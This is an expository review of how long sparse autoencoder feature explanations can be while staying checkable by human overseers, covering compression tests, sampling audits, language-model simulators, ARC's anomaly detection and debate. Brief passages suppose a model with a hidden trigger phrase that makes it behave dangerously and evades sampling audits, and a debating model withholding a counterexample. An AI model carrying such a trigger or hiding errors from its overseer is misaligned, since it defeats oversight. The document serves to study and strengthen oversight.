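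In their example, someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree somewhere else, which takes two words, the invented one and another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better across many situations.

The theory predicts that larger SAEs should keep the features of smaller ones and add new ones, whereas researchers had generally expected features to keep splitting into finer ones. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older statistical method.

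This is good evidence that many features are stable, but a stable feature may still be hard to put into words. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that features rarely match human concepts exactly, even simple ones like first letters. The feature that best covered a letter matched it closely in only 5% of cases. The one for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it represented a B somewhere near the start. The researchers could not find a rule that described it well. One rule they tried scored 0.93 on test tokens from the first-letter task but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

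Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat "atomic" as a choice that depends on what an explanation is for. An atomic unit is one that people use without breaking it down further, even if it can be divided inside the model. They ask for features that each stand for one concept, with no duplicates, no gaps and no unused features. They also want only a few features to be active at once, because a thousand active features would be too many to read even if each were perfectly clear.

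In hundreds of existing SAEs, the features that contributed most to a model's activity were less interpretable than the others and more often duplicated each other. The ten most frequently active features typically made up 7.8% of the activity on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. Averaging interpretability over all features would hide this problem from overseers, because it counts a rare feature as much as a common one.

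If Peng and colleagues are right, though, new words for the hard cases could be more worthwhile than they seemed, because people have more chances to use a feature's name when the feature persists from one SAE to the next. The benefit depends on the training text, since SAEs trained on different collections shared as little as a quarter of their features.

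## When does an explanation become a list that nobody can check?

Some long explanations are much easier to check than others. Suppose one feature is active on "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume", and another on "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". Both lists look random at first, but every word in the first starts with "gu". Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, found such a feature, which is active on the opening "gu" of many otherwise unrelated words. A reader who knows this can guess that the feature is also active on "guitar", and can test the guess.

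The other feature comes from *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its four words all contain an "m" with "st" somewhere after it, but so do "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which the feature's description excludes. The description mentions the letter groups "mstr" and "msta", which would explain those exclusions. But "amnesty" counts although it contains neither group, and "hamstrings" contains "mstr" but doesn't count because the description also excludes plurals. A reader can't tell from the description whether the feature is active on "filmstrip".

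An explanation becomes a mere list when its items don't help the reader predict the next case. The reader then has to check every item separately, because confirming one gives no reason to trust the others. Even after checking them all, the reader doesn't know whether the list is complete.

An explanation becomes a mere list when readers can't predict what else belongs on it. A long explanation can still be predictable. Someone who has read the names of five months can supply the other seven, and would notice if August were missing. Explanations that combine unrelated alternatives can be predictable too. *Semantic Regexes* describes one polysemantic feature as `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. Clothing has nothing to do with Ernest, but a reader can still predict that "scarf" will activate the feature. For a more tangled feature, the explanation in the same notation is a string of exact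 symbols in the context "syntax", including "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then" and ending with an arrow, and nobody could guess the next symbol from the ones before it.

An explanation can also be so vague that it fits almost anything. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the words "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's neuron explanations. One of their examples is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food or just the ingredients of pizza. Such an explanation is hard to disprove because a reader can always decide that an apparent counterexample is related after all.

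McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often human experts gave different features the same label. The 722 features had 235 different labels, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, but a label provides 6.65 bits on average, so a reader who knows the label still has the equivalent of about seven features to choose from.

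A shared label is sometimes good enough. The 101 features come from two models and many layers, and an overseer who only wants to know whether a feature concerns plurals may not need to tell them apart. But the labels also left out details. According to the experts' notes, some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra and others in scientific writing or code. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes containing a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

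### A test based on compression

A rule should be shorter than a list of everything it covers. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a feature is active on exactly 20 of them. Naming one token takes 15.6 bits, so naming 20 in a particular order takes 312. The order doesn't matter, which reduces the cost to

log₂ C(50,000, 20) ≈ 251 bits

where C(50,000, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 tokens from 50,000.

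Suppose a rule takes 45 bits to state, roughly as many as three words take, and its exceptions could be any tokens in the vocabulary. The table adds the bits needed to name the exceptions, but not the few needed to say how many there are.

| Exceptions | Bits for the rule and its exceptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 |
| 5 | 116.1 |
| 10 | 179.3 |
| 15 | 238.9 |
| 16 | 250.5 |
| 17 | 262.0 |

The rule can have up to about sixteen exceptions and still be shorter than the list, although the feature is active on only 20 tokens. For example, a rule that covers four of those tokens and nothing else has sixteen exceptions, one for each remaining token. It is still about half a bit shorter than the list, but a reader would say it explains almost nothing.

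A rule that is far too broad can also pass. If it covers all 20 tokens and many others, picking the 20 from the tokens it covers takes fewer bits than picking them from the whole vocabulary. Suppose the rule is "starts with a capital letter" and covers 10,000 tokens. Picking 20 of those takes 205 bits, so the total, including the rule itself, is 250 bits, which is still fewer than the list takes. But someone who used the rule without the list of 20 would be wrong about 499 of every 500 tokens it covers.

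Requiring a bigger saving helps only a little. If the 20 tokens were picked at random, the probability of finding a description at least m bits shorter than the list would be at most 2^−m. A rule with 15 exceptions saves 12 bits, and a random set would allow such a saving less than once in 4,000 tries. The pattern is almost certainly real, but the rule may describe only five of the 20 tokens. Conciseness, one of the virtues Ayonrinde and Jaburi list, therefore can't establish that an explanation is useful to a reader.

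### Hidden cases and near misses

A better test is whether the explanation helps with cases that its writer hasn't seen. Someone could hide ten of the feature's 20 tokens, write an explanation from the other ten, and pair each hidden token with one that doesn't activate the feature. A reader then has to pick the active token in each pair. Guessing gives five right answers on average, and nine or more only about 1% of the time. A reader given an explanation such as "starts with 'gu'" should get a nearly perfect score, while one given only a list of the other ten tokens would have to guess.

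A vague explanation can pass this test if the inactive tokens are random. Most random tokens aren't plural nouns, so a reader given the label "plural nouns" would do well even if the feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra. The inactive tokens should therefore closely resemble the active ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They look for inactive sentences similar to the active ones because these are better at proving an explanation wrong.

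McCann proposes taking near misses from other features. The scorer gets two texts, one that activates only the feature being explained and one that activates only a similar feature, and uses the explanation to decide which is which. If the explanation fits both features equally well, the scorer will be right about half the time. McCann hasn't yet tried this on real explanations.

Testing an explanation only on near misses doesn't show whether it is just a list, because a list excludes everything that isn't on it. The table shows why both kinds of case are needed to catch the different failures.

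| Explanation | Shorter than a list? | Right about hidden cases? | Right about near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate rule, such as "starts with 'gu'" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Plural nouns", for a feature active only on those in algebra | Often | Yes | No |
| Ten tokens with nothing in common | No | No | Yes |
| A rule for five tokens, plus a list of 15 others | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |

*FADE* distinguishes some of these failures by measuring responsiveness and purity as well as clarity. Responsiveness is high if real texts that contain the described concept activate the feature more than other texts do. Purity is high if the feature's strongest activity occurs only with that concept. One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because texts written from the description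 didn't activate the feature much. Another description was so broad that both responsiveness and purity were low.

*FADE* also examines the top tenth of its sampled features by simulation score, an older kind of score that OpenAI used. These features had slightly worse purity than the whole sample and only marginally better clarity and responsiveness. Choosing explanations by that score alone may therefore favour broad ones.

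*FADE* allows a feature to represent several unrelated topics as long as the description covers them all, so a complete list could get a perfect score. That is reasonable for a measure of faithfulness, but not for a measure of comprehensibility.

A simple category name can hide the fact that an accurate explanation would be a list. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron explanations on sentences chosen to expose errors. The neurons were inactive in 36% of the cases that the explanations covered (false positives), and the explanations missed half of the cases in which the neurons were active (false negatives). For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one explained as "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". If a neuron is active on only some of the days, the accurate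 explanation is a list of those days. OpenAI's own score did not predict how accurate the explanations would be in the new test (the correlation was −0.1). These figures describe single neurons in a 2019 model, so they are mainly of historical interest.

SAE features may have the same problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that features labelled "reasoning" may mostly track surface cues that often accompany reasoning. They test this by inserting tokens into other text and having a language model look for counterexamples. If such a feature is active on words like "therefore" wherever they occur, its accurate explanation is a list of those words.

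### Several descriptions for one feature

If a feature is active on unrelated things, one solution is to describe each of them separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method for this. It takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activity and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then describes each group based on its 20 texts with the highest activity.

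The researchers scored descriptions with a test much like the one for clarity. The score is the probability that a text generated from the description activates the feature more than an ordinary text does, so chance level is 0.5. The last column gives the scores of other methods that produce one description per feature.

| Features | Best of five | Average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
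| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of the five descriptions clearly beats the single one. Part of this advantage comes from having five tries, since the best of five still scored 0.65 when the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The real descriptions scored much higher, so the method did find something. But for SAE features, even the best of the five was no better than a single description. An overseer would also have to read all five without knowing which is best, so the averages are probably more relevant, and most of them are close to chance.

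A list of five descriptions isn't necessarily complete, because the method always produces five, whether the feature has one meaning or eight. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss rare patterns.

One of the researchers labelled the text groups for six features without seeing the model's labels. For a feature that was active on units of time, the two sets of labels largely matched. For a more mixed neuron, both sets included special occasions and US presidents, but only the researcher's included separation and encryption, and only the model's included recollection and personal experiences. One person's labels for six features are limited evidence, but we would expect such disagreement if the items in a group have little in common.

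*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) combined descriptions of the same feature from different methods. Simply joining the descriptions worked better than having a language model summarise them in one sentence.

Combining meanings in one explanation can also turn an "or" into an "and". Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe a feature using only its direction and no example texts. When they gave it two directions at once, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, it produced "love of coffee". They present this as a sign that the model can combine meanings. But the same description would be misleading for a single polysemantic feature that either love or coffee activates, because a reader would think the feature requires both.

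Sometimes an odd collection of texts does have a rule, which becomes visible in how the feature changes the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition, and that makes the model more likely to write about war. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" suggest the connection. So people should look at a feature's effects, as well as the texts that activate it, before concluding that it has no short explanation.

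### Testing rival explanations

Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, treats explanations as hypotheses. A language model writes several rival explanations from the ten texts that activate a feature most, and then writes new texts to test each one. The system accepts the explanation, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text, depending on how active the feature is on these texts. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations.

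Some of these tests use near misses. The standard description of one feature was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't" and turned out to respond to "can't". Another feature was active on locks in computer code, and a test with the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" confirmed that ordinary locks don't activate it.

Han and colleagues also had a language model write new sentences from each explanation, and counted how many of those sentences produced at least half of the feature's highest activity on the original examples. Averaged over 12 layers from three models, the share was 59% with SAGE and 30% with the standard explanations. SAGE did better in all 12 layers, though the results for single layers are rough because only ten features were tested in each. In the deepest layer tested in each model, SAGE's share was 67%, 56%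 and 28%, which means many explanations still failed. SAGE's explanations also predicted activity on existing texts somewhat better, though in one layer there was no difference.

Testing makes explanations more accurate, but it can also make them more like lists. The description with "amnesty" and "Darmstadt" came from SAGE. Another of its descriptions covers word fragments that end in "m", ranked by the vowel before the "m" and by whether they are in capitals, with a note that "em" inside a word sometimes activates the feature too. Each detail may be true, but it also adds to what the reader has to remember.

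SAGE's instructions suggest two or three tests for each explanation and limit the review to three rounds. A few well-chosen tests can refute a wrong rule, as the test with "don't" did, but they can't show that a list is complete.

### A model that works from a list

A better explainer might find a rule behind some of these lists. Others may have no underlying rule because the model itself uses a collection of separate patterns. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found such a collection when they studied how language models solve problems like 226 − 68.

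They first looked for the neurons that mattered by replacing each neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem and measuring the effect on the answer. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) in the middle and later layers were enough to get the right answers.

Nikankin and colleagues then charted when each neuron was active. One neuron is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron only slightly raises the chances of certain numbers, but together they give the most support to the right answer, 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb.

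For each of the four arithmetic operations, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of pattern that people can recognise. They accepted a match when the overlap between the pattern and the neuron's activity was above 0.6, so the matches are approximate. To test whether the patterns mattered, they switched off all the neurons matched to one type of pattern, then repeated this for each type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern dropped by 29% on average, from 95%, and dropped less on other problems.

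Each of these patterns is orderly, so a reader who knows that a neuron responds to answers from 150 to 180 can predict that 163 will activate it. The collection as a whole is much closer to a list, because knowing what a thousand of the neurons do gives little idea of what the next one does. The researchers also found no clear pattern in the remaining 9%.

"The model subtracts" is a far shorter explanation and predicts most of the answers. But it suggests a general method that works for every pair of numbers, and it doesn't help predict the model's mistakes. The list doesn't help much with that either. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons are also inactive on problems that fit their pattern. For example, a neuron might be active for most even first numbers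 but not for 226 − 68. To predict a mistake, an overseer would have to add up the effects of thousands of neurons.

All the models in this study are now old, and they treat numbers up to some limit as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The researchers also defined the types of pattern themselves, so they may have missed a simpler description. If no simpler description exists, any shorter explanation would be less faithful.

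### Checking a list by sampling

An overseer might not have to check every item in an explanation, just as a factory inspector doesn't test every bolt. If an explanation is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the probability that n random checks all come out right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This probability falls to 0.05 after about 3/ε checks, so an overseer who makes that many without finding an error can be 95% confident that the error rate is below ε.

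| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

This is a good but limited reply. To rule out an error rate of 1%, 299 checks are enough whether the list has 50 items or 50,000. If the auditor finds one error, about 470 checks are enough.

Checking a sample of items from the list can reveal wrong items but not missing ones. To find missing items, the auditor also has to sample texts on which the feature is active and check whether the list covers them.

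Checking each feature of a 16,384-feature SAE 299 times would take about 4.9 million checks. At ten seconds per check, one person would need nearly seven years of full-time work. Some bad explanations would still pass. If every explanation had an error rate of exactly 1%, about 800 of them would get through all 299 checks with no errors.

Auditors may also stop checking as soon as the results look good, which makes the usual calculation too optimistic. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* presents a statistical test that remains valid no matter when the researcher stops, and a way to limit false discoveries across many features. Khera applies these to testing whether a feature is necessary for a model's behaviour, but a similar approach might work for checking explanations.

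The main weakness of sampling is that it misses rare cases. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation covers is wrong. OpenAI's score used ten texts, five with the highest activity and five chosen at random, and only a random text containing "2001" could reveal the error. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.05%.

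The rare case may be the one that matters for oversight. Suppose that one in a million of a feature's activations comes from a secret phrase that makes the model behave dangerously, and that the list doesn't mention the phrase. 299 random checks would have about a 0.03% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about three million checks. If the phrase never occurs in the texts the auditor samples from, no number of checks will find it. The error rate would look excellent in either case, because every missed activation counts equally, whether the list omits a trigger phrase or a spelling of "colour".

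If a feature depends on just one token, a computer can test all 50,000 tokens instead of a sample. But there are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens and 125 trillion sequences of three, and many features depend on much more context than that.

Auditors can do much better when they know where to look. Huang and colleagues would catch the error about "2001" by choosing test sentences that the explanation covers, about half of which would contain that year. An auditor given the explanation "starts with 'gu'" can also think to check words with "gu" in the middle, words in capitals and words from other languages. A list of unrelated words offers no such clues to what it leaves out.

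## Can a language model read long explanations on the human's behalf?

Checking the explanations of a single SAE would take one person years, so language models do most of this work. In *SAEBench*, for example, GPT-4o-mini reads a description and predicts which of 14 texts activate the feature. Ten of the 14 are random texts, and most features are inactive on random text, so always predicting "inactive" would be correct about 71% of the time.

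Using a model is also cheap. Having Llama 3.1 70B judge 100 texts for each of 100,000 features costs about $588, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. A longer explanation adds little to that cost. None of the study's scoring methods accounts for length, though the researchers think shorter explanations are generally more useful. A description of the imaginary "starts with S" feature that lists all 50 exceptions could therefore outscore the short version, even if no overseer would read all of it.

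### High scores without the explanation

A good score doesn't even show that the model used the explanation. Chen examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. In these tests, a model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. The website had cut most of the activating texts so that the feature's strongest activity fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. Chen found no sign that the models used this rule, but because it beats their scores without the explanation, those scores are weak evidence of how good the explanation is.

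Giving a model the wrong explanations tests whether it uses them. On texts cut at random places, the predictions of Jev, a commercial model, had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity. When Chen shuffled the explanations among the features, the correlation fell to 0.013, so Jev had been using them.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, got a less reassuring result with explanations of text classifiers, which, for example, assign a biography to an occupation or decide whether a film review is positive. A language model, the simulator, predicted which labels the classifier gave to 20 new texts. In some conditions it was given only the task and the label names. In others, these came with explanations, 20 examples of the classifier's decisions, or both. The explanations were concepts that mattered for each label, the most influential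 words in each example, or reasons in ordinary language.

The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier misclassified half of them. A simulator that always gave the true label would therefore score about 0.5. But simulators that were given only the names of the labels scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If a simulator reproduces a fraction s of the classifier's errors, its score is at most 0.5 + 0.5s, so a score of 0.7 means that it reproduced at least 40% of them. It did this without being given any of the classifier's decisions, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both models to classify.

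Explanations raised the scores only slightly with three of the four simulators, and the pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The content of the explanations also made little difference. For one classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" included the words "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another method's concept consisted of academic words such as "Professor" and counted against the label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

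Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves and that the explanations changed few of their answers. They call this a hypothesis and say their results don't establish that the simulators made no use of the explanations. The hypothesis fits the finding that explanations helped most with easily confused labels, such as "anger" and "annoyance", where the simulators did worse on their own. When the researchers explicitly told a simulator to reproduce the classifier's decisions, even when its own answers differed, its scores generally fell.

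One remedy is to replace the labels with names like "Class_0", so that the simulator can't solve the task without learning what each class is. To test this, Poché and colleagues wrote explanations containing only the hidden label, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. These explanations gave no information about how the classifier decides, but they beat every other concept method in all the anonymised conditions. The simulators could use them to decode the labels and then solve the task as before.

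These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so better models may make more use of explanations. Feature explanations also differ from explanations of classifiers, because a feature has no "true label" that a reader could work out independently. But information can still leak through the test texts. Chen found that delphi, the software released with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, now shows the explainer 10 of the 50 texts it later uses to test the explanation. An explainer could therefore score higher by copying odd phrases from those texts, without describing the feature any better.

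### People and models as readers

Nobody seems to have compared how well people and language models predict a feature's activity from the same explanations, at several lengths. A few studies come close.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 texts, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the activity. The rank correlation between their ratings and the models' scores was 0.59 to 0.69 for the three best scoring methods. The people and the models agreed fairly well about which explanations fit, but the people didn't have to predict anything from the explanations.

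In an experiment in *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read explanations of 50 features and predicted which of two similar texts activated each feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers. The table compares the annotators' results with those from a test in which a language model wrote texts from the explanations. The last column shows how often those texts activated features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

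| Source of the explanations | People's correct choices out of 50 | Success of model-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 | 46% |
| Claude | 40.7 | 40% |
| GPT | 37.3 | 39% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.7 | 20% |
| Neuronpedia's standard method | 31.0 | 21% |

The two orders differ only in the last two places, where the gaps are tiny. The same was true in five of the six combinations of model and layer that He and colleagues tested. This is encouraging because they had trained SAEExplainer to produce explanations that a model can use to write activating texts, and people found these explanations useful too. But only three annotators took part, and their task differed from the model's. The experiment also didn't vary length separately from the method.

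In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared people with SigLIP, an image-and-text model, as judges of neuron explanations. Online workers read a one-concept explanation of a neuron in an image network and selected the pictures that contained the concept. The researchers measured how well these selections matched the neuron's activity, and used the results to compare five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. In one network, people and SigLIP ranked the five methods identically. In the other, they agreed on the best and the worst, but people ranked one method second that SigLIP ranked fourth.

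The workers saw only explanations with one concept. The researchers scored longer explanations with SigLIP alone, describing them as usually more accurate but harder to understand and more expensive to test. For one method, going from one concept to an average of 4.4 raised the SigLIP score from 0.18 to 0.29, but nobody knows how much of that gain a person could have used. Even with single, clear concepts such as "lizard", about 13% of the workers' answers in a preliminary test were wrong.

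In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and language models were given texts that activate the same feature, plus one that didn't belong, and had to pick out the odd one. Across 56 features, the correlation between a person's accuracy and a model's ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. This suggests that people and models tend to find the same features coherent, but neither saw an explanation of the feature.

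### Complex rules are harder for models too

Models might still be useful stand-ins if people and models find the same explanations hard. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested whether models also have more trouble with longer rules. They used an invented word, "bnik", much as the human experiments used "wudsy". A typical example gives the model the information that there are 15 apples and Alice has 10 of them, followed by the question of whether Alice has "bnik" of the apples, and the answer. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model has to answer a new question, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

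The researchers measured a rule's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" has one operator, and "between 5 and 10" has three, because the formula is (x > 5) ∧ (10 > x). They removed rules that nearly always gave the same answers as a simpler rule, since a model that had learned only the simpler rule could seem to have learned the complex one. They then sampled 18 rules for each operator count from one to five.

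Accuracy fell as complexity rose in all four models. In Gemma-2-9B it dropped from 83% with one operator to 66% with five, and in Qwen2-72B, the largest model, from 90% to 74%. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each correlation uses only five averages, and Qwen2-72B's was not quite statistically significant.

So these models do worse on longer rules, as people do in Feldman's experiments. But Wang and colleagues didn't test people on the same rules, so we don't know whether people and models would rank individual rules alike. The models had to discover the rules, which makes the results more relevant to writing explanations than to reading them. An explainer biased toward simple rules may describe a feature as "starts with S" when a more complicated rule is correct, and a scorer with the same bias might miss the error. The models are from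 2024, and current ones can probably handle much more complex rules.

### The same order with different limits

A reader with a much larger capacity can still be informative if it finds the same explanations harder. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can agree about which of two days was warmer although both show the wrong temperature. Let h be people's average score with an explanation and ε the amount by which the model's score differs from it. If people do better with explanation 1 than with explanation 2, the model is certain to rank them the same way when

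|ε₁ − ε₂| < h₁ − h₂

In a made-up case, people predict a feature's activity correctly 90% of the time with a short explanation and 70% with a long one. A model scores 99% and 95%. Its scores put the two explanations in the right order, but they overestimate people's scores by 9 points for the short one and 25 for the long one. An overseer who saw only the model's scores would think the long explanation was nearly as usable as the short one. If the model scored 100% with both, its scores would no longer show which explanation works better for people.

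The order can therefore help someone choose between two explanations, but it can't establish how long an explanation can be before people fail to understand it. If a model with a much larger capacity can't use an explanation, people probably can't either, and the writer should try again. But a model's success doesn't show that people could use the explanation too.

Kenny and colleagues compared 14 models with people in adaptations of five human studies. In one, healthcare workers used explanations to improve a classifier. Twelve models tended to rank the three kinds of explanation as people had, but only five did so reliably. The researchers note that rankings are fragile when people's scores are close together, as they were in that study. They also assume that the explanations are of clearly different types. Two versions of one explanation, one with six exceptions and one with eight, would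 be much harder to rank. Earlier, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* that seven models reproduced most of the conclusions of a single human study.

Models are much worse at judging what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions and compared the ratings with students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28. GPT-5 reached 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models agreed more with each other than with the students, and the questions they got wrong predicted what students found hard even less well than their ratings did.

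Exam questions depend on knowledge that models have and many students lack, so the agreement could be better for logical rules. Still, the results are a reason not to simply ask a model whether an overseer would understand an explanation. Telling the models to act like weaker students had inconsistent effects, though averaging over several such roles raised the correlation to 0.35. Using a less capable model may not work either, since the smallest model in the experiment with the text that didn't belong was the least accurate and also agreed least with people.

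Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that agreement between models and people in one experiment doesn't justify replacing people with models in the next. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people showed none. An experiment on explanation length with simulated readers could therefore show a limit that human readers don't have.

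Their alternative is to have people do part of the reading and use their answers to correct the models'. In a simple version, the estimate of people's average score is

average model score on all explanations + average of (human score − model score) on those that people also read

Suppose a model scores 95% on average over 16,384 explanations, and people score 20 points lower than the model on a random 200 of them. The estimate for people is then 75%. If the gap between people and the model varies a lot between explanations, the model's scores add little precision. The method also estimates only an average, so an overseer can't use it to judge whether a particular explanation is usable.

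### Does a person have to understand the explanation?

All these methods treat the model as a substitute for a human reader. Some researchers doubt that human-readable explanations are the right goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems often have no short explanation. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it may be impossible to reduce what those weights do to something a person can understand. They would start instead from high-level patterns in a model's activity, such as one that tracks honesty, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following single molecules.

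The evidence on explanation length partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Mu and Andreas's formulas for text neurons were still improving at more than 30 terms, and Llama 3 8B seems to do arithmetic with thousands of separate patterns. But parts of a system can have short explanations even when the whole system doesn't, such as the feature that is active on words starting with "gu". With the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, an overseer can verify that a measure of honesty predicts what the model does in tests, and that changing the measured pattern changes the model's behaviour. These tests don't show why the approach works or whether it will keep working on inputs unlike those tested.

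The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants explanations of a model's internal workings that computers can use even if no person can read them. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC's Jacob Hilton proposes to judge such an explanation by adding up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

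ARC's standard for a good explanation resembles minimum description length, in that an explanation can be enormous and still count as good if it removes more surprise than it adds. ARC calls these explanations heuristic because, unlike proofs, they can turn out to be wrong when someone considers another fact.

ARC hopes to use them to detect anomalies. A computer would have an explanation of why the model behaves well in training and raise an alarm if the model later behaved similarly for a different reason. In principle, this could catch a secret trigger phrase that nobody had thought to test. The overseer could verify the definition of the behaviour, the program that does the accounting and the alarm's record on planted anomalies. But when an alarm sounded, the explanation might not help the overseer decide whether the anomaly was dangerous. The proposal also requires a way to find such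 explanations for large models, and ARC was still looking for one when Hilton wrote.

A third group wants models to read the detail and people to check selected parts. The best-known version is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers and try to expose errors in each other's case. The human judge only has to settle the point they end up disagreeing on. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels.

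For a feature explanation, one model might defend "starts with S" as a complete description of feature 6510. The other would point to the word "short", and the overseer could confirm with a single measurement that the feature is inactive on it. This is much more efficient than sampling words at random, and the overseer doesn't need to read the whole explanation. But the overseer can verify only the counterexamples that the second model presents. If that model presents none, the explanation may be complete, or the model may have missed an exception or withheld it.

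Debate also requires the disputed point to be small enough for a person to judge. A list of exceptions meets this requirement because the person can check each one separately. The requirement is harder to meet when a feature depends on several interacting properties, because someone who looks at only one of them can't tell which model is right.
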